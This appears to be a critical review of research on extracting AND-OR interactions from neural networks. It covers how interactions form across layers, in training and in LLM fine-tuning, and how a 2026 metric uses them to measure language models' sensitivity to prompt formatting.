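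*Whose Alignment?* (2026) avoids the problem of selected examples by comparing how ten language models and the European Court of Human Rights use 45 yes-or-no cues in 1,000 decisions on the right to a fair trial. On a scale from −1 to 1, similarity to the court ranged from −0.21 for GPT-5.4-nano to 0.84 for GPT-5.4-mini, and models more similar to the court were more accurate. GPT-5.4-mini had also coded the cues, which may have given it an advantage. The comparison uses a linear model, in which each cue contributes separately, so it can show which facts matter across many cases but not whether a language model connects an action with the right person.

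## How interactions form across layers, training and fine-tuning

Researchers can also extract interactions from an intermediate layer, or from copies of a network saved during training, to see when a combination appears and whether it lasts. Most of this work uses small image networks. The evidence on language models comes from a few small text classifiers and, since May 2026, from seven fine-tuning runs on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

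### Interactions inside a network

The method explains a single score, but an intermediate layer produces thousands of numbers. *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* gets a score from them by training a linear classifier, called a probe, on the layer's output. The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. It learns the same task as the network, whose parameters stay fixed. The layer's score is the probe's log odds for the correct category. The extraction then proceeds as usual, with an error allowance of 4%.

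The study used probes on image networks for handwritten digits and small photographs, and on two language models, BERT-base and DistilBERT, fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative.

For the reviews, the larger interactions in later layers must come from the network rather than the probe. With two categories, the probe's log odds are a weighted sum of the layer's numbers plus a constant. If the probe were applied directly to the embeddings of the separate words, masking a word would change only that word's part of the sum, so every AND effect of two or more words would be zero. This argument fails for digits and photographs, which have ten categories. The log odds of one category then depend on the other nine through a nonlinear function, so the probe can create interactions between patches that the network has kept separate.

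To compare a layer with the final one, the study looks at each group's effect in both. If the signs agree, the smaller absolute value counts as overlap. Anything the earlier layer has beyond that is forgotten, and anything the final layer has beyond it is new. Some invented examples:

| Effect in the earlier layer | Effect in the final layer | Overlap | Forgotten | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
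| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | −3 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

In most of the networks, the overlap with the final layer's interactions started to grow in the early layers, so the early and middle layers had already built up most of those interactions. They also contained many that the final layer lacked. This surplus grew at first, then shrank as later layers removed it. But for large groups of words, the overlap stayed fairly low even in late layers.

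In ResNet-20, an image network, the later layers mainly dropped high-order interactions and added nothing new. In the two language models, the later layers also dropped high-order interactions, mostly ones that other models didn't share.

"Forgotten" and "new" describe what a linear probe can detect, which isn't always what the network uses. A probe may detect a pattern that later layers ignore. A pattern that seems new may have existed earlier in a form that no linear classifier could detect, and according to the study, early layers contain many local patterns of this kind. An analyst could check whether the network uses an interaction by altering the numbers that carry it in a layer and seeing whether the network's final score changes.

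### Two phases of training

*Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes a regular two-phase change in interactions during training. An untrained network has mostly medium-order interactions. In the first phase, medium- and high-order interactions weaken while low-order ones grow, until almost only low-order interactions remain. In the second phase, interactions of increasingly high order appear.

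The medium orders dominate at the start because there are so many medium-sized groups. Ten variables form 252 groups of five but only ten groups of one. If all the effects are random and about equally large, their total strength peaks at order five.

The researchers found this sequence in five image networks (LeNet, AlexNet and three versions of VGG), in a network for three-dimensional objects, and in two language models, BERT-Tiny and BERT-Medium. Both language models are small even for BERT models, and they learned only to classify film reviews. The results don't show that a large model goes through the same phases when it learns to predict text.

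Zhang, Lin and colleagues link the second phase to overfitting, which they measure as the gap between the network's loss (its average error) on test data and on training data. They report that this gap is small throughout the first phase and widens soon after the second begins. Part of this alignment is true by definition, because they set the boundary between the phases at the epoch (one pass through the training data) when the gap starts to grow. The substantive finding is that most of the networks had only interactions of the lowest orders left just before that epoch.

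A network can overfit in this sense while still improving. Test accuracy kept rising in the second phase, and the researchers say the network learns useful and overfitted patterns at the same time.

The choice of threshold may exaggerate the first phase. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, a follow-up paper, counts an effect as salient if it reaches 3% of the average difference between the intact and fully masked scores. This difference is usually small in an untrained network and grows as the network becomes more confident. Suppose it grows from 1 to 10 while a five-patch effect stays at 0.05. The threshold rises from 0.03 to 0.3, so the effect is no longer salient even though it hasn't changed. The threshold can't easily explain the second phase, when higher-order interactions return, because it is unlikely to have fallen.

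### A theory based on noise

*Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* also offers a mathematical explanation of the second phase. It takes the AND effects of the finished network as the target of training, and treats OR effects as AND effects with the kept and masked states exchanged. It then assumes that noise in the network's parameters disturbs each interaction's trigger, which would otherwise be exactly 1 or 0. This disturbance has a variance of 2^k · σ² for a group of k variables and is independent across groups. As training proceeds, σ² shrinks.

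For a given σ², the theory predicts that the network has the effects w that minimise

average over T of [v(x_T) − Σ w_S]² + σ² Σ 2^|S| · w_S²

where v is the finished network's score, the first sum covers the groups S that x_T triggers, and the second covers all groups. The second term works as a penalty that doubles with every added variable. When σ² is large, large groups cost too much. When σ² reaches zero, the penalty disappears and the solution is the finished network's own list of effects.

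If only one group of k variables has a non-zero effect and all other effects stay at zero, the network reaches a fraction 1/(1 + 4^k · σ²) of that group's final effect. The 4^k is the product of two factors of 2^k. One comes from the penalty. The other arises because only one masked input in 2^k triggers the group, so an error in its effect worsens the fit only slightly.

| Variables in the group | σ² = 0.01 | σ² = 0.001 | σ² = 0.0001 |
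|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 99.6% | 100% |
| 3 | 61% | 94% | 99% |
| 6 | 2% | 20% | 71% |

The paper explains the first phase less formally, as the time the network takes to lose its random initial interactions and approach the solution for a large σ².

The preference for small groups depends on how the noise enters. The theory puts the noise in the trigger, which is multiplied by the effect, so doubling an effect quadruples the variance it adds. This creates the penalty that favours small groups. Independent errors in the scores wouldn't create it, because they don't depend on the size of the effect and would add the same amount to the average squared error for every choice of w. The paper calls noise in the trigger a simplifying assumption and supports it with the exponential growth of noise with order in earlier experiments, but independent errors in the scores would produce the same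 growth.

In experiments on the same kinds of image, language and 3D-object networks, the theoretical distribution over orders matched the real one well. However, the calculation starts from the finished network's interactions, and the researchers chose σ² for each epoch to give the best match. The result shows that a single shrinking number can describe how the distribution changes, but it doesn't predict how fast the noise will fall or which interactions the network will end up with. The equations also don't include test data, so the theory can explain why the network learns large groups late but not why they should generalise badly.

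### The 2026 test on image networks

Zhang, Ren and Lou repeated the training experiment with VGG-16, an image network, on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 categories. They trained it from scratch for 256 epochs and extracted interactions from one validation image per category. The two phases appeared again, with low-order interactions gaining strength at first and medium- and high-order interactions growing steadily during overfitting. As in the 2024 theory paper, the curves show only relative strengths.

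They also tested whether interactions generalise by splitting the Tiny-ImageNet training set into two equal halves and training one VGG-16 on each. An interaction in the first network counts as generalisable if it is also salient in the second, with the same sign. The idea is that an interaction the second network has also learned must apply to images the first never saw.

The second network shared more than 70% of the first-order effect but only 32.75% of the sixth-order effect. It shared 42.7% of the positive effect and 31.6% of the negative effect. After only 8 epochs, single patches and pairs held most of the strength and already generalised well.

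This design is better than comparing two ready-made models because both networks have the same architecture and the researchers control the training data. But training also depends on chance, such as the random starting weights, so two networks trained on the same half of the data would also disagree to some extent. Zhang, Ren and Lou describe no such pair in their main text or methods. If such a pair also shared only a third of their sixth-order effect, the low figure would not be evidence about unseen images.

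### Whether large groups are just harder to measure

Alternatively, large groups may generalise just as well but be harder to measure. Bigger groups magnify the effect of small irregularities in the scores, and the typical error for six patches is 5.7 times that for one.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Ten patches form 210 groups of six. Suppose irregularities alone lift 5% of these groups, or about ten, above the threshold in each network, and the two networks also share five real six-patch interactions. The first network's list then has about fifteen entries. The five real ones also appear in the second network's list, but hardly any of the others do. If the effects are of similar size, the shared part is about a third, close to the reported 32.75%, even though every real interaction in this example generalises perfectly.

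The same irregularities would lift almost no single patches above the threshold, so if they were the only cause, the first-order share would be close to 100%. The paper reports just over 70%, so the two networks probably do differ in more than measurement error. The rival explanation could still account for much of the decline from first to sixth order.

*Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* also added slight random noise to the inputs and divided each effect's average size by its variation across the noisy copies. This ratio fell as the order rose, which the study interprets as evidence that low-order interactions are more stable. But the rival explanation also predicts this fall, because if effects of all orders were equally large, the growth of error with order would by itself make the ratio 5.7 times smaller for six variables than for one.

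The study also compared pairs of networks trained for the same task, including image networks on small photographs and BERT-base, DistilBERT and XLNet on film reviews. In both cases, small salient groups were more often shared between networks than large ones. The study treats this as a fair comparison because there can be as many large groups as small ones. For example, ten variables form 45 pairs and 45 groups of eight. But pairs are salient more often, so they are more likely to match by chance. If each network had 20 salient pairs chosen at random, about 29% of the pairs salient in at least one network would be salient in both. If each had one salient group of eight chosen at random, the average overlap would be about 2%.

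Zhang, Lin and colleagues compared the average interactions in training images with those in test images of the same category, and found that the similarity was lower for higher-order interactions. A simple control would be to compare two halves of the training images in the same way, which would show how much the similarity falls with order when both sets come from the training data.

### Mislabelled images

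The best evidence that high-order interactions are linked to memorisation comes from an experiment with mislabelled images. Zhang, Lin and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and small photographs after giving 0.17% of the training images an incorrect label. They then compared 100 mislabelled images with 100 ordinary ones and found that the networks used interactions of much higher order for the mislabelled images.

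Memorisation can explain the difference between the two kinds of image. Amplification alone can't, because the formula amplifies errors equally for both. If a network has learned that one particular picture of a 3 counts as a 7, masking a few patches may make the picture look like an ordinary 3 to the network. The score for "7" then depends on nearly the whole image being present, which produces high-order effects.

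This suggests that the two explanations overlap. The irregularities are part of how the network responds to masked images rather than measurement errors, and a network that memorises single examples probably responds more irregularly. High-order effects can therefore be a useful sign of overfitting even if the network hasn't learned any individual group of six patches as a pattern. But it would be a mistake to read the groups as a list of what the network has memorised.

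Interactions are specific to each input, so they could also show which training examples are hard for a network to learn. The 2024 theory paper suggests watching for when high-order interactions increase on an example, then removing that example or stopping the training on it. High-order interactions alone wouldn't distinguish a mislabelled example from a rare but correct one, and removing the rare one could do harm.

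### Fine-tuning language models

*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* applies these ideas to language models, to find out what happens inside them that could explain two conflicting views of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Some researchers consider it essential because it makes models better at following instructions and at particular tasks. Others have found that it can tie a model to the format of the training examples, teach it a stronger model's style without its ability, or make it forget what it knew.

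| Dataset | Content | Models |
|---|---|---|
| GoEmotions | about 58,000 Reddit comments labelled with emotions | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
| Unilaw-R1-Data | legal questions and answers | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
| Databricks-Dolly-15k | more than 15,000 instructions with human answers | Gemma-3-4B-it |

Each of the seven runs lasted 30 epochs and used LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added parameters instead of the whole model. The input variables were words sampled from the prompt, and the target was the first token of the correct response.

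All the models had already been instruction-tuned before the study, as their names indicate. The runs therefore show the effect of further fine-tuning on a narrower dataset. They can't show whether fine-tuning is essential for turning a raw text predictor into an assistant, where the case for it is strongest.

### What fine-tuning removes, keeps and adds

The study sorts salient interactions by comparing the model before fine-tuning with the model after t training steps:

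- **Removed:** salient at the start but not at step t.
- **Preserved:** salient at the start and at every measurement up to step t.
- **New:** salient at step t but not preserved.

It measures the quality of the interactions by their order, by how much their positive and negative effects cancel out, and by how much of their total absolute effect comes from interactions shared with a reference model. The reference is a different model fine-tuned on the same dataset. Gemma has no reference model, so the sharing results cover six of the seven runs.

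All the runs followed the same course. In a short early stage, the models lost most of the interactions they would ever lose and gained only a few. The removed interactions were mostly high-order, almost completely cancelled each other out, and had almost nothing in common with the reference model. The preserved ones were mostly low-order, and in most cases the reference model shared more than half of their effect. After about 1,000 steps, the set of preserved interactions hardly changed, but their effects kept growing. From then on, the models mainly gained new high-order interactions that cancelled each other out and that the reference model rarely shared.

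The study calls the early stage denoising and the later one overfitting. It concludes that fine-tuning mostly removes noise and strengthens patterns the model already has, and seldom teaches it reliable new ones.

This resembles the two phases in image networks, but those networks start untrained, with random interactions that training then removes. These language models had already learned their interactions from huge amounts of text, so the 2024 theory doesn't explain why they would have so much noise to remove.

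### How much the definitions decide

A preserved interaction has to stay above the threshold at every measurement, which favours large effects. An effect with a 95% chance of passing each of twenty independent measurements would pass all twenty only 36% of the time. If it fell below the threshold once and came back, it would count as new. Large effects are also easier to find in another model, so preserved interactions would be found there more often than new ones even if fine-tuning only made small effects fluctuate. The definition ignores signs, so an effect that went from +2 to −2 could count as preserved.

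The choice of reference model makes the removed interactions look more like noise. Suppose two models both rely on a phrase when they chat about emotions, and both stop doing so once they have learned to answer with a single label. The models shared this interaction before fine-tuning, but the study counts it as peculiar to one model because the reference has already been fine-tuned. Comparing removed interactions with the reference before its fine-tuning would show whether they were noise or patterns that the new task didn't need.

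The curves for new interactions also start at a perfect score, and those for removed interactions start at zero. Neither kind exists before training, so the study had to assign these starting values, and only the later points are measurements.

Another experiment tests whether the preserved interactions are the "backbone" of the model's predictions. The study adds up the effects of one kind of interaction at a time, converts the sum into a probability for the correct token, and calculates the loss on test examples. Preserved interactions and those gained early give a lower loss than removed interactions and those gained late.

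But this largely repeats the result on cancellation. Effects that cancel add up to about zero, which gives a probability of 50% and a loss of 0.69, while effects that add up to 3 give a probability of 95% and a loss of 0.05. Since the target is always the correct token, any set with a large positive sum has a low loss. A stronger test would use the preserved interactions to score several possible answers and check whether the correct one scores highest.

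### How much fine-tuning is enough

According to the study, a small number of training samples is enough to remove much of the noise, and the value of large fine-tuning datasets is doubtful. Its figures make this less clear. Each step used 64 examples, so 1,000 steps used 64,000, which is slightly more than one pass through all of GoEmotions and more than four passes through Dolly. That is hard to call a small number, although the early stage may end well before step 1,000 in some runs.

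The model also sees the same 15,000 answers in each of the thirty epochs, which gives it many chances to memorise them, so signs of overfitting late in the run are unsurprising. They aren't evidence that fine-tuning for one or two epochs does harm, or that training once on thirty times as much fresh data would have the same effect.

The results also don't fully explain why fine-tuning helps in some cases and hurts in others, since all seven runs went through the same two stages. They imply that the outcome depends on when training stops. That is plausible, but data quality, the learning rate and how much the new task differs from the old ones could matter as much, and the study doesn't compare them.

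The account describes fine-tuning better than it predicts its results. The study reports a strong correlation between the growth of overfitted interactions and the gap between training and test loss, but the text gives no coefficient. It also reports no benchmark accuracy, so we don't know whether the models performed their tasks better at the end of the early stage than after 30 epochs, or whether they had lost other abilities.

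The study proposes using interactions to decide when to stop training. To be useful, they would have to work better than the usual method, which is to stop when the loss on held-out examples no longer falls. Extracting the interactions takes 30 to 50 seconds per input, while measuring the loss takes a single run of the model. The extra computation would be worthwhile if interactions gave an earlier warning or detected damage to abilities that the held-out examples don't cover. Testing this would require using each method to choose a stopping point in new training runs, then comparing the resulting models on tasks outside the training data.

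## How interactions change when a prompt is reworded

A language model may answer a multiple-choice question differently when the question ends with "ANSWER:" instead of "Answer:", even though the meaning is the same. Researchers call this prompt sensitivity. The Alan Turing Institute's *Prompt Sensitivity Analysis* quotes a study by Melanie Sclar and colleagues, who found that changing only the format could move a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

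Measuring accuracy shows that the answers changed, but not which words the model used differently. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* tries to identify those words by extracting interactions from each version of a prompt. Researchers at Tongji University published the study at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. Its corresponding author, Wen Shen, also led the 2023 study of OPT-1.3B, so it isn't an independent check of the method.

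### Five formats for the same question

The study covers 50 open models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and InternLM families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions come from ARC, a set of school science questions, and MMLU, which covers many academic and professional subjects. Each question appears in five templates:

1. "Answers:" before the options, "A." before the first option, and "Answer:" at the end
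2. the same with "ANSWERS:" and "ANSWER:"
3. the same as the first with double colons
4. capitals and double colons together
5. the same as the first with "A)" instead of "A."

The analyst masks only the words of the question and its options, and explains the log odds of the correct answer. Five templates give ten pairs to compare for each question.

The answer choices for the question about which animal does NOT lay eggs are chickens, dogs, frogs and turtles. With the first template, the model correctly chooses B, dogs. With the capitals, it chooses A, chickens. The effect of "lay" and "eggs" barely changes, from 0.6242 to 0.6076, but the effect of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" falls from 0.5175 to −0.0594.

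The four-word effect looks like the reasoning the question needs, so its disappearance plausibly explains the error. The pair "lay" and "eggs" shows that an interaction can be stable without being a good reason for the answer. Its AND effect depends only on prompts in which the analyst has masked every other word, including "dogs". Those prompts don't show that B stands for dogs, so the pair's positive effect can't come from matching the question to the right animal.

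### The sensitivity score

The study summarises such changes in a metric called Interaction-based Prompt Sensitivity (IPS). For each interaction, the analyst divides the difference between its effects under two templates by the average of their absolute sizes. If a_S and b_S are the rescaled effects of a group S under the two templates, and Ω contains the interactions that are salient under at least one of them, then

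IPS = average of (1/|Ω|) Σ |a_S − b_S| / ((|a_S| + |b_S|)/2), summed over all S in Ω

The average covers all questions and all pairs of templates. The difference between two numbers can't exceed the sum of their absolute values, so each term lies between 0 and 2.

| Effect under one template | Effect under the other | Contribution to IPS |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6242 | 0.6076 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
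| 0.5 | 0.05 | 1.64 |
| 0.5175 | −0.0594 | 2 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 2 |

The score is at its maximum of 2 whenever an effect changes sign, however small the new effect is. It is also 2 when an effect vanishes completely, so the score doesn't show whether a pattern disappeared or its effect changed sign.

On ARC, scores range from 1.268 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the best model, to 1.752 for Mistral-7B-v0.3, the worst. If every effect kept its sign and shrank by the same factor, a score of 1.268 would mean that 22% of each effect was left, and 1.752 would mean 7%. If each effect instead either reversed or stayed the same, 63% would reverse in Qwen and 88% in Mistral.

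These numbers are high, but even two unrelated lists would score below 2, because about half of their effects would have the same sign by chance. If the smaller of two matching effects is typically a third of the larger, unrelated lists would score 1.5. If it is a fifth, they would score 1.67. Of the 50 models, 29 score above 1.6, so for many of them it is unclear whether the two lists have much more in common than lists from two different questions would. Shuffling the words in one list, as in the chance control suggested for comparisons between models, would settle this.

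### Changed and unchanged answers

When a new template changes the model's answer, about half of the salient interactions reverse sign, and only 2.7% to 6.8% stay similar. When the answer stays the same, 60% to 80% of the salient interactions are still unstable. The study calls this latent instability and describes it as "invisible to traditional output-level metrics". In one example, a model answers D under two templates, but many of the interactions' effects change in sign or size.

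If the signs of the interactions were random, about half would also reverse. The changes can still be real, because when a new template removes an effect, the value left over falls slightly above or below zero more or less at random. But a reversal doesn't necessarily mean that a word group that used to support the answer now opposes it.

The score can change even when the answer doesn't. In a question with four options, the probability of the correct letter can fall from 90% to 40% and still be the highest. The log odds then fall from 2.2 to −0.4, and because the interaction effects add up to this score, some of them must change. This drop is visible in the probabilities without extracting any interactions, so the change in the log odds would be a fairer baseline for the new metric than whether the letter changed.

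Even the log odds of an answer letter can mislead. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues) attributes much of the reported prompt sensitivity to evaluation methods such as likelihood scoring and rigid answer matching. If a model starts its reply with "The answer is" under one template and with "B" under another, the log odds for "B" would be very different, although both replies could be correct. IPS has the same problem because its interactions explain this kind of score.

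### Fine-tuning and size

The study associates four factors with lower sensitivity: fine-tuning, a larger model, a dense architecture, and worked examples in the prompt. It reports the same trends on MMLU.

Fine-tuned models score lower than their base versions in 14 of 15 pairs, by 0.09 on average. The exception is OLMoE, whose score rises from 1.711 to 1.723. Such a consistent pattern is hard to attribute to chance. However, the largest drop, from 1.578 to 1.368, is for Qwen2-7B, whose two versions use different mask tokens, which could explain part of the difference. The study attributes the lower scores to supervised fine-tuning, but some of the models also had other training. The chat versions of Llama 2, for example, were also trained on human preferences through reinforcement learning.

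Size has the largest apparent effect.

| Series and sizes (billions of parameters) | IPS on ARC, from smallest to largest |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 base: 7, 13, 70 | 1.716, 1.628, 1.507 |
| Llama 2 chat: 7, 13, 70 | 1.691, 1.541, 1.433 |
| Qwen2 instruct: 0.5, 1.5, 7, 72 | 1.669, 1.477, 1.368, 1.304 |
| Qwen2.5 instruct: 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32, 72 | 1.684, 1.676, 1.606, 1.565, 1.454, 1.430, 1.268 |
| Qwen3 instruct: 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14, 32 | 1.668, 1.639, 1.484, 1.499, 1.425, 1.406 |
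| OLMo 2 instruct: 1, 7, 13, 32 | 1.739, 1.629, 1.631, 1.623 |

Comparing models within a series is a sensible control because their training is similar. The trend is clear in Llama 2, Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, but OLMo 2 hardly improves beyond 7 billion parameters. In Qwen3, the score rises slightly between the 4-billion and 8-billion versions, which again use different masks.

By contrast, *Prompt Lexical Sensitivity* (Liang, 2026), a summary of a study Liang co-wrote, reports that larger models are more sensitive to wording. Both results could be right, because that study changes the words themselves, and a larger model may be less sensitive to a second colon but more sensitive to a change between near-synonyms. Sclar and colleagues found that sensitivity to format persists with larger models, instruction tuning and more examples. This is compatible with a decline in sensitivity, and an IPS of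 1.268 is still far from 0.

### Experts and examples

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model sends each token to a few of its "expert" subnetworks, so only some of its parameters are active. MoE models were generally more sensitive, but they also had fewer active parameters, and small models are more sensitive. The study therefore compares four pairs of dense and MoE models with similar numbers of active parameters.

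| MoE model (active parameters) | IPS | Dense model | IPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE chat (2.7 billion) | 1.665 | Qwen2.5-3B instruct | 1.606 |
| OLMoE base (1 billion) | 1.714 | OLMo-1B base | 1.632 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B base (3 billion) | 1.642 | Qwen3-4B base | 1.568 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B instruct (3 billion) | 1.580 | Qwen3-4B instruct | 1.483 |

The MoE model does worse in all four comparisons, on MMLU too. The Qwen3 pairs are the most convincing because both models belong to the same generation, whereas the Qwen1.5 model is compared with a newer one. The OLMo result depends on which model OLMoE is compared with, since OLMo-7B scores 1.699, worse than the 1-billion version and almost the same as OLMoE. Four pairs from two families suggest a disadvantage for MoE models, but don't establish one for the architecture in general.

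The study's explanation is that changing the template may send the prompt to different experts. Recording which experts each version of the prompt activates would test this directly.

For the fourth factor, the study adds one, two or three solved questions to the prompt. Sensitivity falls in every tested model, and for most of them the biggest drop comes with the first example. But the printed prompts with examples also include an instruction to choose the best answer and give only its letter, which the five basic templates lack. Either the instruction or the example could therefore explain the first drop. Testing the instruction without examples would separate their effects.

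The examples also stay in place when the analyst masks the question. Even the fully masked prompt shows the model what kind of answer to give, so the masked inputs are less strange. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a more reliable measurement rather than from the model depending less on formatting. The study also tested only templates 1 and 4, the pair with the highest average sensitivity without examples. A pair chosen for its high score tends to score lower in a new test, though probably only slightly.

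### Gains in the smaller groups

The study calls an interaction low-order if it contains up to a third of the question's words, mid-order if it contains up to two thirds, and high-order if it contains more. The egg question has 13 words, so its low-order interactions contain one to four words, its mid-order interactions five to eight, and its high-order interactions nine or more. The interaction between "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" has four words and is therefore low-order, although it is an example of severe instability.

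On average, low-order interactions are the least sensitive and high-order ones the most. All four factors reduce the sensitivity of low-order interactions the most, mid-order ones less and high-order ones very little. The Tongji researchers find this unexpected, since low-order interactions were already the most stable. They suggest that stable simple patterns are easier for models to learn than stable complex ones.

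The pattern is less surprising if most high-order effects are noise. Their sensitivity would then stay close to the value for unrelated lists, whatever the model's size or training. Only interactions with a detectable signal could improve. Those are mostly interactions between few words, because the error grows as 2^(k/2) for a group of k words.

The study divides each reduction by its starting value, which increases the contrast between low-order and high-order interactions for three of the factors. In an invented example, a reduction of 0.15 is 12.5% of a low-order score of 1.2 but only 8.3% of a high-order score of 1.8.

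The overall IPS also gives every salient interaction the same weight. A model with more high-order salient interactions would get a worse score than another even if their interactions of each order were equally stable. Some of the difference between models' scores could therefore reflect how many high-order interactions pass the salience threshold.

### The missing repeat

Measuring how much of the score comes from the rewording requires a baseline score without any rewording. The experiments in the appendices vary the threshold, dataset, task and type of rewording, but none extracts interactions twice from the same prompt. The baseline matters because two extractions from the same BERT model overlapped by 21%, so the IPS between them would probably have been high even though the input had not changed.

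*Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* (Li, Papay and Klinger, 2025) distinguishes between instability in model outputs caused by random choices during text generation and instability caused by the prompt. The Tongji study removes the random choices by always taking the most probable token. This makes the answers repeatable, but doesn't measure the uncertainty of the AND-OR split.

Where several lists have almost the same penalty, a tiny difference between two templates' scores could change which list results. Repeating the run on the same prompt might not reveal this, because if the study starts every γ at zero, as Li and Zhang do, the second run would give an IPS of 0. A useful reference would start from random γ values, or add very small errors to the scores before solving for the split.

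Numerical precision is another possible source of such errors. The study's models ran with 16-bit numbers. The raw value behind a token's probability is commonly between 16 and 32, where neighbouring 16-bit numbers are 1/64 apart, so rounding typically causes an error of about 0.005. If these errors are independent, the error in an AND effect of 13 words is about 90 times larger, or 0.4. Repeating the same prompt wouldn't reveal this error, because the rounding would be identical, but the values would round differently with a second template, and the change would be counted as sensitivity. For a pair of words, the error would be only about 0.01, so rounding can't explain large changes in small groups.

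Calculating IPS with AND effects alone would remove the split as a source of change, though not the small irregularities in the scores.

### What the other checks can answer

The study's main evidence for the metric is that models with a lower IPS give the same answer more often across templates. This supports the metric, because we would not expect such a correlation if IPS measured only an arbitrary choice of split. But the 50 models differ greatly in size and quality. A weak model may respond irregularly to masked text and also change its answers often, which would produce the correlation even if IPS mostly measured the irregularities. Comparing questions within one model would be more informative. If IPS is a good metric, it should be higher for questions where the template changes the model's answer than for questions where it doesn't.

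Interactions partly follow the output, since they change more often when the model's answer changes. If every interaction that doesn't stay similar counts as unstable, 93% to 97% are unstable when the answer changes, compared with 60% to 80% when it doesn't. Part of this gap arises because the interaction effects have to reproduce the model's score, which usually changes more when the answer changes.

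The model rankings are nearly identical at 16 thresholds, but comparing them can't reveal extraction noise because every threshold applies to the same extracted effects. If small, unreliable effects caused most of the sensitivity, a stricter threshold should lower the scores. Yet raising the threshold from 0.05 to 0.20 increases the scores of 27 of the 50 models. The score of Mistral-7B-v0.3 rises from 1.720 to 1.779, while that of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct falls from 1.328 to 1.222. The increases may occur because the metric includes an interaction if it passes the threshold under either template, so a strict threshold selects effects that happened to be unusually large under one template and are likely to be smaller under the other.

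Another appendix compares changing capitalization with adding symbols, such as a second colon. Nine of ten dense models are more sensitive to added symbols, while five of six MoE models are more sensitive to changed capitalization. Noise unrelated to the prompt would not produce this pattern. But the two kinds of change differ on average by only 0.02 to 0.03 on scores of around 1.6, so the type of change has very little effect on the score.

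The results also extend to the open-ended instructions in Dolly, but the study tested these mainly on the Llama 2 family. The Dolly rewordings include reordered instructions and paraphrases, such as "losing their hair or bald" for "bald or balding". Reordering keeps the same words, so the interactions are easy to match, but a paraphrase replaces some of the input variables. The appendix doesn't explain how to match a group that contains "characters" with one that contains "figures". A model that treats those two words differently may be reacting to a relevant difference.

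To show the advantage of IPS, the study tests two simpler metrics that compare the numbers in the model's last layer under different templates. Neither consistently rates fine-tuned models as more stable, which the study treats as a flaw in the metrics. But this assumes that fine-tuned models are more stable, which is one of the findings IPS is supposed to support. One of the listed contradictions is also a mistake. The text describes Llama-2-7B's chat version as less stable by distance, but the table shows the distance falling from 75.12 to 66.51, which indicates greater stability.

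*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* claims in its summary for general readers to have found the "internal root cause" of prompt sensitivity. The interactions describe in detail how the model's scores change, but not why capital letters change them. To establish the cause, researchers would have to find the part of the network that responds to "ANSWER:", alter it, and check whether both the four-word effect and the correct answer about the dogs return.
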